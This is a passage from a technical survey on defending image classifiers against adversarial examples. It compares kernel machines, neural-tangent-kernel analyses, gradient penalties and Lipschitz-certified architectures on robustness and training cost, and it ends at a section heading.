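Some separate evidence suggests that undefended kernel machines can match defended networks. For each of 423 KMNIST images, Yadav and colleagues searched for the smallest change that fooled each model. For the median image, undefended kernel logistic regression withstood a change nearly twice as large as either adversarially trained network did. It also withstood larger changes on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST. When changes were measured in the Euclidean norm, Laplacian ridge regression did about as well as networks adversarially trained with a budget of 1.

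The comparison at a budget of 40 puts the networks at a disadvantage, because the researchers had trained them for a budget of 16. Networks trained for 40 might have kept much more of their accuracy, and retraining them would take minutes.

### Reasons for caution

Kernel logistic regression, the most robust of the kernel machines, had lower clean accuracy than almost every other model. With the Gaussian kernel, it scored 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST, while WideResNet scored 93.6%. The adversarially trained version scored 88.4% on KMNIST, seven points below undefended LeNet, which is a serious drawback where attacks are rare.

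The kernel machines' advantage also shrinks on harder data. They beat the fully connected network on four of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, by up to four points, but LeNet did about as well as they did in the Euclidean norm and better in the max norm. On SVHN, one Gaussian kernel machine had 62.6% clean accuracy. Recursive feature machines, which repeatedly reshape the kernel to emphasise the input directions that matter most, raised this to 82.5%, but robust accuracy at a budget of 8 fell from 34.4% to 21.3%. This suggests that the Gaussian kernel machine was robust partly because it hadn't learned the finer patterns that made the recursive feature machine more accurate.

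On Adult, a set of census records, the network was more robust. Under the mildest attack its accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 51.2% for kernel ridge regression and 38.0% for the recursive feature machine. Kernel methods did better on the other two sets of records, but the best kernel method was different for each.

Yadav and colleagues list as a limitation that the standard attacks were developed on neural networks, but they expect gradient attacks to work well on kernel machines because the loss should be smooth. They checked with an attack called SPSA, which estimates the slope from the model's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. If SPSA lowers accuracy more than PGD does, the model's gradients are a poor guide for PGD, a problem known as gradient masking. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly all models, which is evidence against gradient masking in those models. The exception was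 the random-feature version of the Laplacian kernel, where one model's accuracy at a budget of 8 was 84.6% under PGD and 30.1% under SPSA.

The check can't rule out an attack stronger than both. Such an attack may exist for Laplacian logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy levels off at large budgets, falling only from 33.8% at a budget of 32 to 26.0% at 55, while both support vector machines drop almost to zero. Levelling off can mean that the attack is getting stuck. The researchers also ran only one of the four attacks in Croce and Hein's combined test.

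Earlier work was less favourable to kernel machines. Wang (2021) studied linear and kernel classifiers in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* and concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". According to Yadav and colleagues, Wang's kernel machines were support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the table, the Gaussian support vector machine is the weakest kernel machine under attack in almost every column, and on KMNIST it is slightly less robust than LeNet at every budget shown. Yadav and colleagues also found that smoother kernels were less robust on three of four datasets, and that a narrower Laplacian kernel often gave more robustness and lower clean accuracy. A kernel machine's robustness without adversarial training therefore seems to depend on the kernel and its width.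 Wang reached a compatible conclusion from theory, that clean and robust accuracy are more likely than not to diverge, so anyone who wants robustness should aim for it directly, through the choice of model family or training objective.

### Very wide networks are kernel machines

The division between the two families breaks down for very wide networks. As the layers of a network grow towards infinite width, training by gradient descent with very small steps gives the same result as fitting a kernel machine. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel,

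Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′),

where w stands for the network's weights. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same small changes to the weights alter the outputs for both. In the infinite limit, the kernel depends only on the architecture and stays fixed throughout training.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) showed in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* that an attacker can use this. With a fixed kernel and a squared loss, a formula gives the network's output at any time during training. Anyone who knows the architecture and the training data can therefore compute the gradient of the finished network and take a gradient-sign step before the defender has trained anything.

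The tests used two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, on the MNIST digits and on the cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Attacks computed from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks' own weights, and eventually brought it to zero.

The earlier operation count was for an attacker who doesn't have the weights and trains a substitute network. Here that attacker solves one system of equations instead, with 10,000 unknowns for the cars and aeroplanes. The networks needed 100,000 passes through the data, so by a rough count the attacker does at least ten thousand times fewer operations than ordinary training takes. However, the attacker needs the training data, and the method works only while the network stays close to its kernel limit, which is not true of most networks that people use.

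In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked it in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that it moved further from its starting point under adversarial training than under ordinary training, but settled much earlier. Once the kernel has settled, the network behaves much like a kernel machine, and a simpler, faster procedure might be enough to finish training. When they froze the kernel partway and continued adversarial training, training didn't collapse, but progress seemed to stall.

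In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4. They then froze its kernel, discarded what the network had predicted so far, and fitted a new model on that kernel using only clean images. Any robustness in the new model therefore had to come from the kernel.

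| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs adversarial, no freezing | 81.6% | 51.8% |
| 100 epochs adversarial, then clean on frozen kernel | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| 10 epochs adversarial, then clean on frozen kernel | 81.7% | 62.1% |
| 100 epochs ordinary, then clean on frozen kernel | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| 100 epochs ordinary, then adversarial on frozen kernel | 84.9% | 76.2% |

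*Each second stage lasted 100 epochs.*

The robustness remained, and switching after ten epochs did better than adversarial training for the full hundred. This required freezing the kernel. When Loo and colleagues let it keep changing after the tenth epoch, robust accuracy fell to about 45%.

Switching early would also save time. According to Loo and colleagues, training on a frozen kernel takes about twice as long per epoch as ordinary training. If seven attack steps make an adversarial epoch eight times as long as an ordinary one, 10 adversarial epochs followed by 100 on the frozen kernel take as long as 10 × 8 + 100 × 2 = 280 ordinary epochs. Relative to 100 ordinary epochs, the defence overhead is 2.8, compared with 8 for adversarial training throughout. The most accurate combination in the table would have an overhead of about 17, because its second stage needs attack steps on the slower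 frozen model.

These robust accuracies may be too high. Loo and colleagues measured them with PGD and note that nobody has established how well PGD works against frozen-kernel models. The result for ordinary training is especially doubtful. The network itself had no robust accuracy, yet a model fitted to its kernel without any altered images apparently reached 41%, with a standard deviation of almost ten points over three runs. Under an attack designed for these models, much of the robustness might disappear, and with it the saving in training time.

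## Gradient penalties as a cheaper defence

Yadav and colleagues defended kernel machines with a gradient penalty instead of an inner search, which made training take hundreds or thousands of times as long. On neural networks, a similar penalty multiplies training time by only about 2 to 2.5. Meyers and colleagues mentioned such penalties in 2024 but thought them unlikely to work well, because they add run time and may not stop a well-tuned attack.

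### Replacing the search with a slope

For a small change δ, the loss at the altered input is about L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ. An attacker with budget ε can raise the second term to ε‖∇L(x)‖, where the norm on the gradient is the "dual" of the norm that limits δ. With a max-norm budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes, as in the penalty that Yadav and colleagues used. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The defender can then minimise

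L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖

without looking for δ at all.

For a small attack budget ε, a gradient penalty is nearly the same as adversarial training. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) considers a defender who averages the loss on each original input with the loss on its altered version. To first order, this average equals the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty of weight ε/2.

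The two-feature classifier from the start, f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, has a logistic loss of 0.371 at the input (0.5, 0.4). The absolute slopes of the loss add up to 0.93. With a budget of 0.03, the estimated worst loss is 0.399 and the true worst loss is 0.400. With a budget of 0.3, the estimate is 0.650 and the true value is 0.744, so a budget ten times as large makes the error about a hundred times as large. The estimate is too low even though f is linear, because the logistic loss curves upwards as f falls.

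The estimate can be useless for other classifiers. The table compares four of them at the same input with a budget of 0.3. One uses GeLU, a smooth variant of the ReLU function max(0, z). GeLU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Output | Loss at the input | Estimated worst loss | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 | 0.371 | 0.650 | 0.744 |
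| The same, multiplied by 10 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 1.313 |
| 0.8 − 10 · ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) | 0.371 | 0.371 | 1.463 |
| 0.8 − 10 · GeLU(x₂ − 0.5) | 0.250 | 0.528 | 0.888 |

The attacker can fool all four classifiers. Multiplying the output by 10 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it makes the classifier so confident at this input that the loss is almost flat there and the penalty is small. The ReLU classifier is completely flat at the input, so its penalty is zero, even though its output drops steeply once x₂ passes 0.5. The GeLU version already slopes at the input, so its penalty reflects part of the vulnerability.

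### Differentiating a gradient

Reducing the penalty requires computing how the input gradient changes with the weights. The program computes the loss, backpropagates to get the input gradient, and then differentiates through both computations. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this procedure in the early 1990s as "double backpropagation", to help networks generalise.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) counts two network passes per batch for ordinary training, five with a gradient penalty, and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. Each further PGD step adds two passes.

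| Training | Passes per batch | Relative to ordinary training | Gradient penalty's cost relative to this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 250% |
| Single-step adversarial | 4 | 2 | 125% |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 8 | 4 | 63% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 16 | 8 | 31% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 22 | 11 | 23% |

Their timings agree closely with the count. On eight GPUs, a batch took 0.75 seconds in ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with three-step PGD. The penalty therefore takes less time than adversarial training with two or more PGD steps, but probably a little more than single-step training.

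A defender can also avoid the second derivative by estimating the gradient's Euclidean length with a finite difference. This length equals the slope of the loss along the gradient's own direction d, so (L(x + hd) − L(x))/h is a good estimate of it when h is small. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, used finite differences of this kind because they found that double backpropagation did not scale to ImageNet. They trained robust ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors. If h equals ε, the penalised loss is exactly L(x + εd), the loss in single-step adversarial training, so the two defences differ only in the size of the step along the gradient.

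### The two methods cited in 2024

Meyers and colleagues cited two papers on penalties. One of them, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017), revived double backpropagation as a defence. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the squared Euclidean length of the loss gradient in small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in various typefaces. They attacked the networks with the single-step gradient sign method, a version of it that aims for a chosen wrong class, and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels at a time.

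The penalised networks were good at resisting altered inputs made for other networks, and at large budgets they usually did better than networks with single-step adversarial training. They were much weaker when the attacker used their own gradients, and the inputs that fooled them also fooled all the other networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the strength of the penalty by its performance against transferred attacks, so they did not tune it for an attacker who has the weights.

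They present these accuracies only as curves. For JSMA and the repeated version of the targeted attack, they replaced accuracy with human judgements because, in their view, many images that fooled the penalised network looked like the attacker's target. Eleven people judged a sample. For the digits, they chose the target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network and 2.0% of those that fooled the ordinary one. An attacker who has to make a 0 look like a 6 has not found much of a flaw in the classifier, but a study of eleven people can't establish how often this happens.

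The penalty slightly more than doubled the time per batch. Their adversarial training, which used both the original and the altered version of each batch, roughly tripled it. They noted that penalised networks might also need more batches to converge.

The other paper, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalises the outputs instead of the loss. A network with K classes has K outputs before the final conversion to probabilities, and the Jacobian is the table of their slopes with respect to every input feature. The penalty is the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes. To first order, an attacker must move an input by at least

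(lead of the correct class over the runner-up) / (√2 · ‖J‖),

where ‖J‖ is the size of the Jacobian in this sense. Because the penalty acts on the outputs, a classifier can't shrink it by becoming more confident, as the second classifier in the table above does with the loss gradient.

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained each network normally and added the penalty in a second phase. They tested it with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it until the label changes. The table gives the average length of the change DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the input's length.

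| Training | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: change needed | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 20.7% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial | 99.0% | 22.4% | 88.9% | 1.2% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.3% | 23.4% | 88.6% | 1.4% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4% | 34.2% | 89.2% | 3.4% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.0% | 36.3% | 88.5% | 6.0% |

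The Jacobian penalty looks much better than adversarial training here, but the adversarial training was a weak version that barely changed the network on CIFAR-10. A better attack than DeepFool could also shrink all of these distances. The Jacobian penalty also did best against the single-step attack. Against JSMA, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST.

Jakubovitz and Giryes say the penalty adds one backward pass per update. That seems too low, since they also say it needs K gradients, one for each class, and an ordinary backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. Running K passes would be a nuisance with ten classes and prohibitive with ImageNet's thousand. A defender can avoid this by giving each output an independent random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, the squared gradient of the weighted sum equals the sum of the outputs'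 squared gradients, so one random combination per update is enough for a noisy estimate of that sum.

Neither paper tested its method against PGD in the form that Mądry and colleagues had made standard. The closest later test comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who trained a ReLU network on ImageNet with a penalty on the loss gradient. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.8%, compared with 31.6% for the same network with adversarial training. This result supports Meyers and colleagues' doubts about the older method.

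### Gradient masking

A gradient penalty could also cause gradient masking, in which a network has no usable gradient at an input, so it can withstand PGD but is still easy to fool. Yadav and colleagues checked for this in their kernel machines.

Two of the small classifiers above are examples. Multiplying the linear classifier's output by 1,000 instead of 10 makes the loss gradient at (0.5, 0.4) so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and PGD never moves. The ReLU classifier also has a zero gradient there, and a random starting point within the budget has a nonzero gradient only a third of the time. But an attacker can fool both classifiers with the altered input (0.2, 0.7), computed on the original linear classifier.

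Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this happen in defensive distillation, an older defence they tested for comparison. The defender trains a network with its outputs divided by a large number, here 50, and removes the division afterwards. On two of the three datasets, the loss gradients of the distilled networks vanished and the single-step attack often left the image unchanged. Images made to attack another network easily fooled the distilled networks.

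If a defence really works, direct attacks should instead do more harm than transferred ones. This was true of Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks. Their weakness against direct attacks made them less secure, but it suggests that their gradients were still informative.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked their main ImageNet model, a transformer with smooth activations, more thoroughly. Its accuracy was 63.6% under an attack transferred from an adversarially trained model, 54% under direct PGD with 100 steps and 51.6% under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based parts made the model misclassify only another 0.02% of images, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew. Finlay and Oberman also report no gradient masking. These results make masking an unlikely explanation for the robustness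 of the better models, although gradient penalties can in principle cause it.

### Where the straight-line estimate runs out

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared gradient penalties with adversarial training on small ReLU networks for CIFAR-10. They trained networks with penalties, single-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at many strengths, and then attacked them all with PGD. Every method gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability, except a penalty on differences between the gradients of the outputs, which did worse at high strengths. But the attacks could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8, and the linear approximation gets worse as the limit grows.

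Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also showed that gradients grow with the size of the image. Consider one output connected to d pixels. Its starting weights normally have a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the output the same size for any d. A max-norm attack adds up the effects of all d pixels, so its total effect is proportional to d/√d = √d. They proved the same growth for a wide range of ReLU networks before training. By this rule, a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels makes an untrained network about 14 times as vulnerable as a 784-pixel digit does. In their experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary training but faded under sufficiently strong PGD training.

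They also found that, as training went on, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. A penalty acts only at the training examples, and a network can be smooth there without being smooth elsewhere, so a penalty may not protect the network on new images.

Some researchers therefore try to control how quickly the gradient changes. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the loss surface much less curved around each input. Their method, CURE, penalises the curvature directly, and they report robustness comparable to adversarial training with less computation. In 2019, Chongli Qin and others introduced local linearity regularisation (LLR), which penalises departures from the straight-line estimate and still uses a few PGD steps. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for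 Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead penalises an upper limit on the whole network's curvature, calculated from limits for its layers.

Alberto Bietti and others connected these penalties to kernel methods in 2019. They treated a network as a function in the feature space of a suitable kernel, where it has a length ‖f‖, as a kernel machine does. If two inputs are never further apart in feature space than in input space, moving an input by a distance r changes the output by at most r‖f‖. Keeping ‖f‖ small would then protect the network at every input, not just at the training examples. Nobody can compute ‖f‖ for a real network, but the steepest slope at any input is a lower bound on it. A gradient penalty reduces that lower bound, which doesn't guarantee that ‖f‖ is small. Upper bounds come from the sizes of the layers' weight matrices.

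### Results on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained the strongest results for a plain gradient penalty. They took a Swin transformer, a modern image network, already trained normally on ImageNet, and trained it for another 100 epochs with a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss. The table gives budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
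|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

*Robust accuracy under AutoAttack.*

At an attack budget of 4, the gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. At a budget of 1, its robust accuracy came within half a percentage point of adversarial training's. However, the adversarially trained network was trained for a budget of 4, and training for a smaller budget might have widened the gap at 1.

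The choice of activation function explains much of the difference from earlier, weaker results. The researchers replaced the ReLUs in a 50-layer ResNet with smooth functions and trained each version with both defences.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | PGD, 3 steps: clean | PGD, 3 steps: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
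| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation raised robust accuracy by at least 23 percentage points with the gradient penalty, but by only one or two with adversarial training. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient of a ReLU network has jumps that gradient descent can't handle. With the penalty, the ReLU network also lost most of its clean accuracy, so the training itself had failed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues successfully trained small ReLU networks with weaker penalties, which suggests that the problem arises when the penalty has to be strong. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training also failed without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

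Curvature probably explains the rest of adversarial training's lead. The penalised and adversarially trained transformers had equally small gradients on average at the original images, but the penalised network's gradients grew faster along the direction of attack, and its loss rose further. A stronger penalty raised its robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered its clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

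### Newer penalties

Since then, researchers have looked for penalties that need less computation or protect against more of the changes an attacker could make. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains the network so that its loss gradient points along the input. To first order, changes at right angles to the input then do not affect the loss. That leaves the attacker one independent direction, which is scaling the whole input up or down.

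Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid input gradients. At each layer of a ReLU network, they take the difference between the values before and after the activation and pass it through the remaining layers without applying their activations. The result estimates a direction in which the outputs are especially sensitive. The penalty is the loss after adding a random multiple of this vector to the network's outputs.

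On MNIST, an epoch took about 5.4 seconds with ordinary training and 12.7 seconds with the gradient penalty, a defence overhead of 2.4. Each PGD step added 2.65 seconds, so the overhead would have been slightly higher with three-step PGD and about 20 with 40 steps. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the attack budget as a fraction of the image's Euclidean norm.

| Budget | Ordinary | Johnson and Rim's penalty | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
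|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD training at budgets up to 0.02, but an undefended network also comes within half a point there, so this isn't much of an achievement. At larger budgets, where a defence matters, three-step PGD was clearly better and took about the same time. They also chose their final model from 25 training runs with different random starts. If all 25 are counted, their method saves no time over a single run of 40-step PGD.

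### Testing the 2024 verdict

Meyers and colleagues wrote that a gradient penalty adds run time compared with ordinary training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which concerns methods for explaining a network's decisions, also describes the computation such penalties require as substantial and recommends smoother activations instead. Like adversarial training, a gradient penalty adds computation only during training.

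Training with a gradient penalty takes less time than PGD training. In the earlier count for a training set the size of MNIST, seven-step adversarial training had a cost gap of 480,000 for one input. A gradient penalty would narrow that gap by about two thirds, to 150,000.

The fastest single-step methods are harder to beat. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalty reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for three-step PGD. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the fastest single-step method reached 48.6% on a similar network, with an estimated overhead of only 1.3 to 1.6. The training recipes differed, but the penalty doesn't look like the best choice for small images. It may be more useful for large models, where a failed run wastes a lot of compute. On the ImageNet transformer, single-step training collapsed after its 43rd epoch, while the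 penalised network finished training.

Whether a gradient penalty offsets the attacker's success depends on the network and the budget. Penalties on older ReLU networks mostly don't at ordinary budgets. The penalty raised the transformer's robust accuracy from zero to 51.6%, and running AutoAttack for longer helped the attacker very little. Meyers and colleagues published their verdict a few months before these results appeared, and the two papers they cited had tested neither a smooth activation nor a well-tuned PGD attack.

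## Architectures built to be stable

A defender can also redesign the network so that a small change to the input can't change the output much. Meyers and colleagues (2024) concluded that such designs, like gradient penalties, add run time and may not stop the attacker. The work they cited, *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022), studies networks that reconstruct images rather than classify them.

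### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

A medical scanner often takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is the image, the matrix A describes the scanner and e is a small error. Many images fit the same y, and a common choice is the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Colbrook and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of measurements, some network returns this image. They also proved that, for some of these problems, no training algorithm can find that network, whatever data it has.

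A two-pixel image gives a simplified version of the difficulty. Suppose the scanner makes one measurement, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, and both coefficients are close to 1. The right answer is close to (1, 0) if a₁ is slightly larger and close to (0, 1) if a₂ is. An algorithm can read the coefficients only digit by digit. If all the digits so far agree, it can't keep reading until they differ, because the coefficients might be equal and it would never stop. It has to return an answer at some point, and the unread digits can then make either image the right one. Any answer is at least 0.7 away from one of the two. A random guess would be right half the time, and in the theorem, too, no algorithm can succeed with a probability above one half.

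The barrier depends on the accuracy required. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems where no algorithm can reliably get K digits right, getting K − 1 right may take arbitrarily many training examples, and getting K − 2 right takes only a fixed number. Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the limit by training two kinds of network on 8,000 examples with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. In one case the errors were about 0.26 and 0.30, and making the training data a million times more precise didn't reduce them.

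Algorithms can compute stable networks under extra conditions. The images must be nearly sparse, meaning that a few wavelet coefficients describe them well, and the scanner must tell sparse images apart:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ C · ‖A(x − x′)‖

for any two sparse images x and x′ and some constant C. The two-pixel scanner fails this test, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) give almost the same measurement. When the conditions hold, an algorithm can compute the weights of what Colbrook and colleagues call a FIRENET (fast iterative restarted network) from A itself. Its layers carry out the steps of an optimisation method, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. For magnetic resonance imaging, a suitable random choice of measurements meets the scanner condition with high probability.

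Colbrook and colleagues tested stability by searching for small changes that distort the reconstruction most. Such changes completely deformed the output of AUTOMAP, a published network for magnetic resonance images. Changes at least as large had little effect on a FIRENET, even though the researchers had tuned the search much harder against it. Its error stayed at most about as large as the change. They also trained another network on noisy measurements. That network passed the stability test, but its reconstruction lost a small line of text that they had added to an image.

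Little of this carries over to classifiers. A classifier only has to put an input on the right side of a boundary, not reproduce an answer to K digits, and no known matrix A links a photograph to its label. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) does extend the paradox to classification, proving that, for many simple problems, training a ReLU network with a fixed architecture produces an inaccurate or unstable network, even though accurate and stable ones exist. That limit applies to adversarial training too. Both papers are about whether a suitable algorithm exists, not how long it takes to run, so they don't support the claim that a stable architecture adds run time.

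### Limiting how far the output can move

A more practical approach starts from the Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L·r. Distances here are Euclidean. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, L is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and for ReLU, L is 1. The product of all the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

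This bound can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two constants is 4. Dividing each matrix by its largest stretch brings the bound down to 1, but the two layers then shrink every input to a quarter of its size, so the bound is still four times too high. Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they only rotate or reflect inputs, which preserves their length.

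Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes extra work. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains the main methods. Penalizing departures from orthogonality is simple but makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Many researchers instead compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula whose result always meets the limit. The program has to evaluate and differentiate this formula in every training pass, but for most of these designs it can store the finished matrices, which keeps prediction fast. A newer method updates the weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices.

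With L known, a single forward pass can certify an input. The certified radius is

(highest output − second-highest output) / (√2 · L).

The √2 comes from the smallest change in the outputs that closes the lead, which lowers the top output and raises the runner-up by equal amounts. Suppose L is 1 and the outputs for three classes are 1.7, 1.2 and 0.4. The lead is 0.5, so no change to the input shorter than 0.35 can alter the label. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this input passes at a budget of 72/255 (0.28) and fails at 108/255 (0.42), both of which are standard test budgets.

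A large lead does not guarantee any particular radius unless L is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2 on one photograph, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24. Multiplying a network's outputs by a constant can lower a loss-gradient penalty, but it does not enlarge the certified radius, because L grows by the same factor as the lead.

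The choice of L during training still matters, because a tight limit lowers clean accuracy. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) adjusts L after every epoch, tightening the limit when the network is overconfident and loosening it when the network is underconfident. Training settled on the same L from four different starting values, so a defender doesn't have to train a separate network for each candidate value.

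A Gaussian kernel machine needs no special architecture to limit its Lipschitz constant, which is at most ‖f‖/σ. Anyone can compute this bound from the stored examples. For the small machine with examples at 0 and 2, the bound is 1.315. The output at x = 0.5 is 0.558, so the certified radius is 0.558/1.315 ≈ 0.42, while the actual distance to the boundary is 0.5.

### Certified accuracy and what it takes

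Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given budget. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best known attack.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks up to two billion weights. They replaced convolutions, which are awkward to keep orthogonal, with a step that shifts some channels of the image by one position. They compared the result with earlier designs, including BRONet from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

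| Network, CIFAR-10 | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images added | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images added | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

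*The last three columns give certified accuracy at each Euclidean budget.*

Hu and colleagues don't include adversarially trained networks, but a rough comparison is possible with *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2021), which trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.3% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, which is slightly larger than 108/255. The best certified accuracy at 108/255 without generated images is 49.0%, from an older design with only 71.6% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network scores higher even though it was trained for a max-norm budget, but 53.3% is an upper limit on its robust accuracy and 49.0% is a lower limit on the other network's, so the real difference could be smaller or reversed.

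On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues also timed training on a machine with eight H100 processors.

| Network, ImageNet | Weights | Minutes per epoch | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The billion-weight LipNeXt trains faster than BRONet, which has a twelfth as many weights, largely because LipNeXt can use low-precision arithmetic. Each update also needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per weight matrix. For a matrix of width C and a batch with T image positions, the forward and backward passes take about 3TC² individual multiplications, and the extra matrix multiplications take at most 5C³. With a width of 4,096 and an assumed 50,000 positions, the extra work adds 14%, so the defence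 overhead would be about 1.14, lower than for any form of adversarial training except the "free" kind.

That figure does not reflect the main demand on resources, which is the size of the network. Even with two billion weights, the network reaches 57.0% clean accuracy, whereas the adversarially trained ImageNet transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 77.2%. Transformers are hard to certify because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other and so have no Lipschitz bound. More data helps, but slowly. According to Brau and colleagues, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

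A certificate can also be wrong because of the program that computes it. A common method for finding a matrix's largest stretch underestimates it until the method converges. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the network's true constant is 1.38 instead of 1, and every certified radius is 38% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check of one published certifier that found worse errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.4% of handwritten digits at a budget where attacks succeeded on most of them. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports critical errors in other implementations, found while testing the paper's own library of orthogonal layers.

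### Cheaper changes to the network

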